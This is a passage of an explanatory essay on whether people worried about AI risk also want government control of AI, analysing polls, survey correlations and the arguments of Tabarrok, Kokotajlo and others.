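# Concern about AI risk and support for government control of AI

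## The claim and the three questions in it

Concern about AI risk is worry that artificial intelligence will cause serious harm, from lost jobs to human extinction. Many people who voice it also want governments to restrain the technology. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (April 2024), the economist Maxwell Tabarrok wrote that worry about AI safety and calls for government control are "highly correlated but they should not be". He argued that governments have poor incentives to deal with these dangers, and that fearing AI is therefore not by itself a reason to want the state to control it.

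The claim has two parts, that people worried about AI want governments to control it and that they should want this. Surveys can measure whether they do, but whether they should depends on what governments would do with the power and what everyone would give up in exchange. Both parts also rely on the terms "concern" and "government control", each of which covers things that have little in common.

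### Kinds of harm

Tabarrok divides AI risk into misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm that people do with AI, such as using it to help make a weapon. Misalignment is harm from AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish the two by who the adversary is. It is either the user, who tells the system to do something harmful that its developer did not want, or the AI system, which knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. They add two more categories, mistakes and structural risks. A system that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a line without knowing that the line needed maintenance. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

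Their definition of misuse covers only harm that goes against the developer's wishes, so a government that built its own AI and used it to spy on its citizens would not count as misusing it. Tabarrok's broader sense, which includes that case, is necessary in a debate about state power.

Reducing misalignment can also increase the risk of misuse. A system that reliably does what its operator wants is well aligned, but that reliability also makes it useful to an operator with bad aims. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. "Catastrophic" here means harm on the scale of mass death or worse. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future.

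AI risk also includes everyday harms such as job loss, fraud and fake intimate images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, puts fraud and weapons together under malicious use, loss of human control under malfunctions, and effects on jobs under systemic risks. A person who tells a pollster that AI is worrying may have any of these in mind, and people easily shift from one to another. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Altman's own warning that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs." Tabarrok cites the exchange as a sign of what politicians do with warnings about extinction. It is also a reason for caution about survey data, since two people can give the same answer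 about "AI risk" and mean quite different things.

### Forms of government control

Government control means any binding state power over AI. Regulation is the part of it that works through rules on private developers and users.

The weakest form of control is disclosure, which requires developers to report certain facts but leaves them free to build what they like. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who answered Tabarrok in the comments under the essay, wants companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project.

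Mandatory testing requires developers to look for danger as well as report it. Google DeepMind already tests its models voluntarily. As Shah and colleagues explain, the company gives a model tasks that stand in for dangerous abilities, decides in advance the score at which misuse becomes possible, and adds safeguards if the model reaches that score. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such practices remain largely voluntary, though a few legal regimes have begun to require some of them.

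Licensing reverses the default, so that a developer may not build or release a model until an official approves it. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, has mocked proposals in this direction from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as a "DMV for AI" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*). DMVs are the American offices that test and license drivers.

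A pause halts the development of more powerful AI for a time or until developers meet set conditions, while a ban has no planned end. Who has to stop also matters a great deal. Kokotajlo worries about a "selective pause" that spares the large leading companies, the ones he most wants to stop.

State ownership, partial or complete, is at the far end. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that a public fund take 50% of the stock of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) discusses this plan in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* and wants to replace it with a different one. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published two months later, Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (2026), who is not the senator, made the case for taking over the companies. Kokotajlo's most ambitious option would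 move all research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most mental work, into a single United Nations project whose member states would vote on each major training run. Ownership was a fringe topic when Tabarrok wrote, but by mid-2026 the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute judged, in *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, that the argument over rules was already giving way to one over who owns AI.

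This order ranks the forms by how much power the state gets, not by how safe they are. A government with half the votes in an AI company could use them to slow or speed up the company's research.

### Regulator, user and builder

A state can regulate AI companies, use AI in its own army, police and offices, and build AI itself. In a state-run project, one government or a group of them owns or directs the development of advanced AI. People who say "government control" often mean just one of these roles, and a dispute in early 2026 showed how much confusion this causes.

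Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and for decisions to kill people made by AI alone. Anthropic refused the Trump administration's demand to drop these limits, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation previously applied only to foreign adversaries. Many people who had long asked for AI regulation took Anthropic's side. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused them of inconsistency, writing that everyone who had favoured government control of AI was "now opposed to government control of AI".

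The podcaster Rob Wiblin was one of the accused, having called for more government oversight for years. In *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026), he answers that a single scale from less to more government control is too crude. Someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for safety and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes. Wiblin seems plainly right. The Pentagon was acting as a user of AI who wanted fewer limits on its use, while the people Andreessen had in mind were asking for a regulator who would impose more. A state can also do both at once, for instance by licensing private laboratories while exempting its own armed forces. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that Congress cannot settle all the rules for the state's own conduct ahead of time, because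 every government system involves too many separate choices about how to build and deploy it.

### What a correlation would look like

A correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that says how closely two measures rise and fall together. At 1 they move in perfect step, at 0 one gives no help in predicting the other (at least along a straight line), and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. Take 100 invented people who answer two yes-or-no questions:

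| | Want state control | Do not want it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Not worried | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Among the worried, 90% want control. Among the unworried, 40% do. To get r for a table like this, multiply the two cells where the attitudes match, subtract the product of the two cells where they clash, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

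r = (72 × 12 − 8 × 8) / √(80 × 20 × 80 × 20) = 800 / 1,600 = 0.5

The same totals can also occur without any correlation. If 64 of the 80 worried people and 16 of the 20 unworried people want control, the share is 80% in both groups and r is exactly 0. As before, 80% of people are worried and 80% favour control. A poll that reports only these two totals therefore cannot show that the attitudes are correlated, however large the totals are, because that requires answers to both questions from the same people.

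Even a real correlation of 0.5 would not show what causes it. Worry may produce support. For example, someone might read about AI and engineered viruses and decide that the government should oversee AI companies. Tabarrok assumes something like this in replies to readers, where he says that fear of AI motivates most advocacy and that others can use the fear to support bad policies. Support could also produce worry, since a person who already wants the state to restrain large companies has a motive to believe, or at least to repeat, that their products are dangerous. Or a third factor, such as distrust of those companies, may produce both attitudes. Schneier calls the concentration of power among "tech oligarchs" the most urgent risk from AI. Someone with that distrust could well rate AI as dangerous and also want limits on its owners' power, without either opinion having led to the other.

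Which account is true matters in practice. If worry about AI drives support for regulation, a campaign that frightens people will raise demand for it. If distrust of companies causes both the worry and the support, the same campaign may have little effect on demand, and a corporate scandal unrelated to AI safety could raise it more.

### Four combinations of views

In the table, 16 out of 100 people hold the combination of views that runs against the correlation. There are real people who hold each of the four combinations.

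Kokotajlo is worried about AI risk and supports government control of AI, though he does not think well of regulation in general. He describes its supporters as thinking that "regulation often sucks or misfires, but we have to try", because a world without it looks worse to them. He says he would campaign only for AI regulation he thinks would work.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel worries about AI but opposes government control of it. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), he calls the creation of superintelligence "a terrifying, unprecedented thing" and says nobody is qualified to be its steward, but he does not think that moving the job from companies to the government would be an improvement. Much of his fear is of a state with AI that never questions an order. He does want laws against specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and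 laws that restrict government surveillance. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, describes a similar position held by writers who expect AI disasters and accept the need for targeted rules, yet oppose the actual bills that are proposed. A survey that asked about regulation in principle would count those writers as supporters.

Whether someone counts as unworried and in favour depends largely on which worry is meant. The linguist Emily Bender (2023), in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an article with the sociologist Alex Hanna, wants effective regulation based on research into "real harms, not glorified press releases about existential risks". When Senator Sanders hosted a panel on AI as an existential threat, Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, described it as a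 stage in his "descent into doomerism". Bender is unworried about extinction but very worried about present harms, so her cell depends on which of the two the question is about. People can also support state control for reasons other than danger. The think tank People’s Policy Project (2026) treats public ownership of AI as an open question for anyone who, like its author, does not want the technology banned, and adds that disliking AI does not settle who should own it.

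Vice President JD Vance spoke for the unworried opponents in Paris in February 2025, when he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future and warned that excessive regulation might kill the industry just as it was taking off. But people do move between cells. About a year later, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that a new AI model was leading officials in the same administration to reconsider their scorn for AI safety.

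### Three questions

Vance's colleagues may have been right to reconsider, but "AI is dangerous" does not by itself imply "the state should control it". That conclusion needs two more premises: that control would make the feared harm less likely, and that the reduction in risk would be worth the benefits given up. Tabarrok's sentence therefore raises three questions. Do people who worry more about AI also tend to support state control of it? Does state influence over AI raise or lower the risk of catastrophe? And how much benefit is it worth giving up to reduce that risk?

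Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. In the invented table, r is 0.5 whether regulators are competent or hopeless, because it is calculated from people's opinions, not from what governments do. Proof that licensing prevents disasters would not show that worried people favour it, since some of them, like Patel, also fear the state. The question about risk may have more than one answer, because a reporting duty could lower the risk of misalignment while a military AI programme in the same country raises the risk of misuse.

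The trade-off is a separate question, as an exchange under Tabarrok's essay shows. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, calculated how much a one-year pause would have to reduce risk to be worth it for people alive today. About 0.7% of people died each year before the pandemic. If advanced AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay would mean that many more deaths, and the pause would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.7 percentage points to make up for them. Kokotajlo accepted that threshold for anyone who cares mostly about people now living, but guessed that a pause at the right moment would improve the odds by ten points or more. Barnett put the whole risk at not much above 10% and doubted that any policy could reduce it by that much.

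Some policies may have almost no drawbacks. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that safer development need not mean slower progress, and propose that governments avoid heavy rules for now while they build the ability to regulate well later. If they are right, the third question is easy to answer for such measures but still hard for a pause or a ban.

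## What opinion polls show

Most Americans worry about AI, and most want the government to regulate it more. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat). In the same poll, 91% thought it important for the country to have guardrails for AI, and 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if development slows. These separate totals don't show whether the two attitudes are correlated across individuals, which is what Tabarrok's claim is about.

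### Worry and demand for rules in 2026

Other pollsters find similar majorities with different questions. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Of these, 64% considered the pace of AI development in the US too fast and 8% too slow (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). These respondents supported a goal for the government without endorsing any particular law.

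Misuse worries more people than misalignment, though many fear both. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, yet they wanted to slow development, not stop it. People also worry about everyday harms. In Navigator Research's October poll, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people picked their top two concerns from a list. Safety and security came first with 44%, but that option combined scams and cyberattacks with threats to humanity. Economic harm and social harm, such as fake content, got 35% each.

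Navigator found that 66% wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens conducted between 17 February and 20 March 2026. In that survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said it had done about the right amount and 8% said it had done too much. Both polls measure whether people want more or less regulation, but not how much. Someone who wants companies to report accidents and someone who wants a ban on larger models would give the same answer.

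Support for regulation also holds up when polls mention its possible drawbacks. Change Research, a polling firm, asked 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026 to choose between stricter AI rules and the American lead over China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred the stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. Voters may still care about the race, since a majority in a 2025 survey by the same firm also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down. Quinnipiac asked a more general question and got a more lopsided result, with 81% choosing safety and 14% choosing to stay at the forefront of innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten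 Human Survival* (2026). Respondents don't have to give anything up when they answer, so these results show which aim they rank higher, not how much growth or military advantage they would sacrifice for it.

Nearly all of this evidence is American, and it may not apply to other countries. In June 2025, half of US adults told the Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries in Pew's research. A year later, Pew put the US share at 52%, up from 37% in 2021.

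### Why two majorities do not make a correlation

If a single poll of 100 people had produced both Quinnipiac's 73% who worry about human survival and Navigator's 66% who want more regulation, between 39 and 66 people would both worry and want more regulation.

If 73% of people are worried about AI and 66% want more regulation, then between 39% and 66% hold both views. The overlap can't exceed 66% because only 66% want more regulation. It can't be below 39% because, even if all of the 34% who don't want more regulation are worried, the other 39% who are worried must want it. If worry made no difference to support for regulation, the overlap would be 73% of 66%, or about 48%.

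| Overlap | Worried people who want more regulation | Unworried people who want more regulation | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible | 39 of 73 (53%) | 27 of 27 (100%) | −0.44 |
| No relation | 48 of 73 (66%) | 18 of 27 (66%) | 0 |
| Largest possible | 66 of 73 (90%) | 0 of 27 (0%) | 0.85 |

In the first row, worried people are much less likely than others to want regulation. This is far-fetched, but the totals alone do not rule it out.

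Larger majorities must overlap more. Quinnipiac's 73% and 86% come from one sample, so at least 59% of its respondents must both worry about human survival and support mandatory standards. It would be correct to say that most Americans hold both views. But at that 59% minimum, every unworried person would support the standards, compared with only 81% of the worried. When support is close to universal, there is little difference between people for worry to explain.

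### Optimists, pessimists and daily users

Breaking down the answers to one question by the answers to another gives better evidence. Annenberg published such a breakdown, and it shows that pessimists are more likely to want regulation. The government had done too little to regulate AI according to 83% of people who expected its effect on the United States over the next ten years to be very negative, 57% of those who expected equal good and harm, and 43% of those who expected a very positive effect.

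The published percentages also allow a rough estimate of r. Out of every 100 respondents, 22 expected a very negative effect, and about 18 of those 22 thought the government had done too little. So did about 47 of the other 78. That leaves 4 strong pessimists and 31 others who did not think so:

r = (18 × 31 − 4 × 47) / √(22 × 78 × 65 × 35) ≈ 0.19

This is a positive but modest correlation. It would probably be somewhat higher if the calculation used the full scale from "very negative" to "very positive" instead of splitting people into two groups. It is modest mainly because so many people who are not strong pessimists also want more regulation. The 43% figure for the greatest optimists could easily be off by ten points, since they made up only 7% of the sample, or roughly 90 people.

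Worry about jobs is also associated with support for government control of AI, so the association does not depend on fear of extinction. In a March 2026 CBS News survey of 2,500 adults, people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely than others to want government policy to restrict its use.

Some people who are not mainly anxious about AI want more regulation of it. In Navigator's poll, 40% of frequent AI users were more hopeful than anxious and 26% were more anxious than hopeful, but 62% wanted more regulation. At least 36% of frequent users therefore wanted more regulation without being mainly anxious, even if the 62% included every anxious user. Among people who love the technology, 57% wanted more regulation.

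Annenberg's second survey, of 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July, supports the same conclusion. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. The two groups differed much less on whether the government had done too little, with 71% of non-users and 63% of heavy users saying it had. Much of the demand for regulation evidently comes from people who expect AI to do at least as much good as harm. They may want rules because they use AI often and want it to be safe.

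People can like AI and use it and still worry about it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, found that 48% of daily users described themselves as worried about AI, almost the same as the 50% among all adults. Many users will count as worried if asked whether they are worried, but as hopeful if asked to weigh hope against anxiety.

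Comparisons between age groups are much less helpful. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reported that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, against 41% of those under 35. Younger voters were also less keen on compulsory government review of new models (50%, against 65% of all voters), so worry and support appeared to go together. In Annenberg's summer survey, however, younger adults were gloomier. 47% of those under 30 expected a negative effect, against 30% of those 65 and over, yet the two groups were almost equally likely to think the government had done too little (74% and 70%). The surveys asked different questions, and Annenberg used a panel based on random sampling, whereas the AI Policy Institute used opt-in panels, whose members sign up for surveys themselves. Age groups also differ in many ways besides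 how much they worry.

### How the question changes the answer

Americans' support for government control of AI safety depends a good deal on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June and found that 62% preferred government-led safety standards, while 24% preferred company-led ones (*AI Toplines*, 2026). The wording probably increased support for the government option. Under that option, the government would set "clear safety standards" and check compliance. Under the other, companies would write their own standards and judge whether they were meeting them. Respondents who disliked companies judging their own compliance were offered no alternative except government-led standards.

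This seems to conflict with the polling firm Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (April 2026). Of the 2,840 voters surveyed, 43% named the companies that develop AI as primarily responsible for its safety, 28% named the government, and 26% named an independent third party. Yet 57% of the same sample thought that the government should regulate AI significantly, and another 34% wanted some regulation. These answers are consistent if "responsible" means having the duty to make a product safe. People hold carmakers responsible for brakes that work and still want the state to set rules for brakes. The AI Policy Institute's question was about who should write and enforce the standards, which is closer to government control.

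When polls offer more choices, many people prefer someone who is neither a company nor the government. Navigator let respondents pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside both government and the industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration with 33%. AI companies got 21%, as did an international organisation such as one run by the United Nations, and 17% of respondents trusted none of the bodies listed. The Future of Life Institute (2025), another advocacy group, asked who should decide how advanced AI develops. International scientific organisations were among the top choices, ahead of technology companies, which came fourth. The label matters here as well, as the word "scientific" seems to attract people who would not choose a body linked to the United Nations.

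Experts can bind a company only if a law gives them the power, so trust in experts is not really an alternative to government control. Quinnipiac found 86% support for compulsory independent standards. This may best describe what the public wants, with the state making compliance mandatory and someone else deciding what safety requires. Similarly, in a 2025 Gallup survey reported by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), 72% of respondents wanted independent experts to run safety tests, while 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

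Support for a ban or a pause varies the most, depending on the alternatives offered, so any claim that "Americans want a pause" should list those alternatives. The AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, to last until research shows that such systems would be safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban. Only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety measures, which 66% preferred. Many of the ban's supporters, then, chose it because it was the only form of control on offer. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. By contrast, when Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI and outlaw superintelligence, more than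 two-thirds agreed with it, Common Dreams reported.

Support for oversight in general is more stable. Across eight wordings in the AI Policy Institute's survey, it ranged from 59% to 78% and always exceeded support for the alternative by at least five to two. Several of the questions also included opponents' arguments. Support was lowest for letting government experts test models for national security risks, where the wording included a warning about too much government influence over private companies. It was highest for mandatory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation. One organisation wrote all eight questions, so the results do not independently confirm one another, but other pollsters' results point in the same direction.

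Some poll questions cannot show whether concern about AI risk correlates with support for government control, because they ask about both at once. The AI Policy Institute asked whether people agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and, in the same item, that "Congress should ensure this risk is addressed", and 84% agreed. Respondents who saw the risk but distrusted Congress could not say so, and neither could those who wanted Congress to act for other reasons.

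### Party and confidence in government

People can also support regulation without trusting the government to do it well. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May whether they expected Washington's policies to "make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways", and 67% did not. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) cites an earlier Fox News poll in which 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

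Republicans and Democrats have traded places on which party is more skeptical of the government's ability to regulate AI. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively in 2024, when Joe Biden was president. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, the figure had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats. People seem to be judging whoever runs the government as much as government in general. Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* supports that reading. In March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, but only 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the EU and 54% trusted the United States.

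Party differences in worry about AI are less clear. Pew found almost none in June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. The Democratic share had risen from 31% in 2021. Polls from autumn 2026 show Democrats more worried than Republicans. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Politics may explain part of the change, since the Republican president opposes slowing AI down, but Pew and YouGov also asked different questions.

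| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| **Worry** | | |
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, June 2025) | 51% | 50% |
| AI developing too fast (Labow, September 2026) | 76% | 54% |
| Risks very serious (YouGov, September 2026) | 53% | 29% |
| **Support for regulation** | | |
| Government has done too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026) | 80% | 58% |
| Want strict regulation (Rutgers, July 2026) | 62% | 57% |
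| Want more regulation (Navigator Research, October 2026) | 74% | 61% |
| **Doubt about government** | | |
| Little or no confidence in it to regulate AI (Pew Research Center, February 2026) | 74% | 61% |
| Policy will not ensure appropriate use (CBS News, May 2026) | 80% | 47% |

In 2026 Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans, more supportive of regulation, and more doubtful that the government would regulate it well. The gap in support for regulation depends on the question. It is 22 points when Annenberg asks whether the government has done too little, which invites people to judge the current administration, but only 5 points when Rutgers asks whether AI should face strict or minimal regulation. Most Republicans also favour more or stricter rules in all three polls. Neither party gains much from these views, since 23% of adults trust the Democrats more to handle AI, 21%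 trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither, according to Labow.

Many people must both want AI regulation and doubt the government's ability to provide it. In Annenberg's spring survey, 77% of Democrats thought the government had done too little about AI. In Pew's February survey, 74% had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively. The surveys overlapped in time, and both counted independents who lean towards a party as members of it. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 51% of Democrats held both opinions, give or take a few points of sampling error. It takes statistical studies to test whether distrust of government weakens an individual's support, but these Democrats already accept much of Tabarrok's premise about government and want it to do more anyway. Kokotajlo's reluctant support for regulation is apparently common.

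## Whether the same individuals worry and want control

People who see AI as dangerous are more likely than others to want it controlled. Seeing AI as dangerous correlates strongly with support for slowing or banning advanced AI, but only weakly with the general view that AI needs regulation. Worried people also don't seem much keener than others on having the government, rather than companies, write the rules.

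### Slowdowns and bans

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest correlations. It surveyed 1,099 US adults online between May and July 2023. Respondents rated four statements about danger from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and the other three were that robots or AIs may harm the respondent personally, people in the USA, and future generations. A person's perceived risk is the average of the four ratings. Agreement was lowest for extinction (mean 3.86) and highest for harm to future generations (mean 5.07).

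Bullock and colleagues measured support for a slowdown with three statements on the same scale. One supported public campaigns to slow AI development, another supported government regulation to slow it, and the third, which was reverse-scored, opposed such regulation. Three more statements measured support for bans on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train such systems, and on developing sentience in AI.

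Perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for a slowdown and 0.64 with support for bans, whereas the rough estimate from Annenberg's poll was only 0.19. Other differences between people could produce part of these correlations, for instance if women both rated AI as riskier and liked bans more. Bullock and colleagues therefore used regression to estimate how support varies with perceived risk among people who are alike in age, sex, race, income, education, political orientation, exposure to AI and three kinds of trust. The standardised coefficients for perceived risk were 0.49 for a slowdown and 0.59 for bans.

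A standardised coefficient is measured in standard deviations, which are roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average. In this survey, one standard deviation is 1.62 points for perceived risk and 1.56 points for support for a slowdown. A coefficient of 0.49 means that if two people are otherwise alike but one rates the risk 1.62 points higher, that person will on average score about 0.76 points higher on support for a slowdown (0.49 × 1.56) and almost a full point higher on support for bans. No other measure in the survey predicts support as well. Demographics and exposure to AI account for 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding trust raises this to 28% for a slowdown and 20% for bans, and adding perceived risk raises both to 46%.

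The true relation is probably somewhat weaker. Agreement with any statement about risk counted as worry, and agreement with any statement about bans counted as support, so people who tend to agree with whatever a survey asks would appear both worried and supportive of bans. The statements also overlap in content, since a ban on AI "smarter than humans" mostly makes sense to someone who already expects such AI to be dangerous. Bullock and colleagues tested whether one common factor lay behind all the answers and found that it accounted for 37% of the variation, below the 50% usually treated as a warning sign, but they don't consider the test conclusive.

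Only two of the six policy statements mention government. A public campaign is not government control, and two of the three bans are explicitly global, so no single state could impose them. The correlations are therefore better evidence about wanting AI to slow down or stop than about wanting the state to have power over it. The data are also more than three years old. ChatGPT had then been public for little more than half a year, and many respondents had probably never thought about banning data centres.

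### Trust in government and in companies

If people judged regulation by how well they expect the state to do it, trust in government should predict support for regulation. Bullock and colleagues conclude that it does, but the simple correlations between trust and support are slightly negative. They measured trust with a single question about how much people trust governments as one part of the AI system, and with an index that combined this question with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI.

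| | Correlation with support for a slowdown | Coefficient with other kinds of trust held constant | Coefficient with perceived risk held constant too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government (index) | −0.05 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Trust in government (single question) | −0.28 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.14 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.46 | −0.37 | −0.18 |

The sign changes because people who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies, and people who trust AI companies tend to oppose a slowdown. In the first comparison, the effect of trusting companies hides whatever trust in government does by itself. With two predictors, the coefficient for trust in government is its correlation with support, minus the part that runs through trust in companies, divided by the share of its variation that it does not have in common with trust in companies. The correlation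 between the index and trust in companies is 0.50, so:

coefficient = (−0.05 − (−0.41 × 0.50)) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.155 / 0.75 ≈ 0.21

This is already close to the 0.23 in the full model, which also controls for trust in AI technologies and demographics. The pattern is the same for bans. The index has a correlation of −0.01 with support and a coefficient of 0.20, while the single question has a correlation of −0.20 and a coefficient of 0.09.

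Both results are correct. People who trust governments more are, if anything, less likely to want a slowdown across the population as a whole, but slightly more likely to want one when compared with people who trust companies and AI equally. The effect is also much smaller for the single question than for the index, and two of the index's three questions concern the state's power. Most of the 0.23 may therefore reflect a belief that regulation can work, which is different from trust. Tabarrok doubts that governments have good reasons to use their power well, and none of the questions measured whether people share that doubt.

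People who worry about AI tend to trust governments less. The correlation between perceived risk and trust in government was −0.31 on the single question. It was −0.26 in a survey of seven countries in December 2025, so the pattern isn't limited to the United States or to 2023. Unusual faith in the state is evidently not why people who are afraid of AI want restrictions.

Distrust of AI companies is a more plausible common cause of worry and support, because trust in companies correlates at −0.39 with perceived risk and −0.41 with support for a slowdown. But when Bullock and colleagues held trust in companies and the other variables constant, most of the relation between perceived risk and support remained (0.49 compared with 0.60 originally for a slowdown, and 0.59 compared with 0.64 for bans). Distrust of companies, at least as this survey measured it, can therefore explain only a small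 part of the correlation. It may affect support for bans only through worry, because its coefficient falls to about zero when perceived risk is added to the model.

None of this shows that worry causes support, since all the answers come from one survey taken at one time. Testing the direction of causation requires experiments that change how worried people are.

### Regulation of any kind

The correlation is much weaker in newer and broader data. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated AI on a scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk" for society, and said how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. Average agreement was 5.28 out of 7. The correlation between the two answers was 0.11.

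The survey's design explains part of the difference from Bullock and colleagues' results. A person who expects both great benefits and great dangers has to choose the middle of the scale, and so looks only moderately worried. The survey measured each attitude with one question instead of an average of several, so careless answers affect the results more, and 39% of respondents failed an attention check. Respondents also rated risk and regulation on different types of scale, which removes some of the false correlation caused by people who agree with everything.

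With country, demographics and other attitudes held constant, people on the "risk" side of the scale scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than people on the "opportunity" side, a modest gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. People exactly in the middle scored lowest, 0.21 points below the "opportunity" side. They may include many who have no opinion about AI and choose the midpoint for most questions. This dip lowers the correlation, because a correlation measures only how well a straight line fits.

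Lundgren and Tallberg also found that neither ideology nor trust in government predicted support for regulation. They measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the state's duty to provide for people. On a seven-point scale of support, people on the left and right differed by little more than a tenth of a point. People with high trust in their government scored 0.12 points higher than people with low trust, which was not a statistically significant difference. Even the top of its margin of error was below 0.3 points. Consistent with this, Americans' average support was 5.40, above the seven-country average, although only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share among 30 countries in Stanford research reported by AllSides.

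The large gaps between Republicans and Democrats in American polls do not contradict this result. Party differs from economic ideology, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask people to judge their current government's record on AI.

In a German study, worry had almost no relation to wanting rules but a clear relation to wanting stricter ones. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews from June 2023 with 1,506 people, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to those whose probabilities depend on it. An algorithm found the arrows that best fitted the data, within limits set by the researchers, such as allowing no arrows from attitudes to demographics. The arrows show which answers help predict others, but they do not prove causation.

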